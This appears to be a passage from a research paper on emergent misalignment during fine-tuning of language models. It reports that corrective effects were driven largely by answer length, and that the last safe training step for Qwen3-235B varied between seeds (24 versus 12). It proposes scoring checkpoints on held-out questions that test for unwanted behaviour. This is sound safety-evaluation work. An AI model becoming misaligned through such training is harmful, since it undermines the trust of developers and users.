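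*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the phenomenon is brittle. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. When the answer lengths were equal, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. If such superficial features of the data matter this much, a stopping point that is safe for one data set may not be safe for another.

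A stopping point found in one run may not hold for a second run on the same data. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other, so a developer who used the first number for the second run would have trained for twice as long as was safe. The questions that test for unwanted behaviour are never part of the training data, so a developer can merge the training and validation sets and still score every checkpoint of the retraining run on those questions, keeping a second set of questions for the final test.
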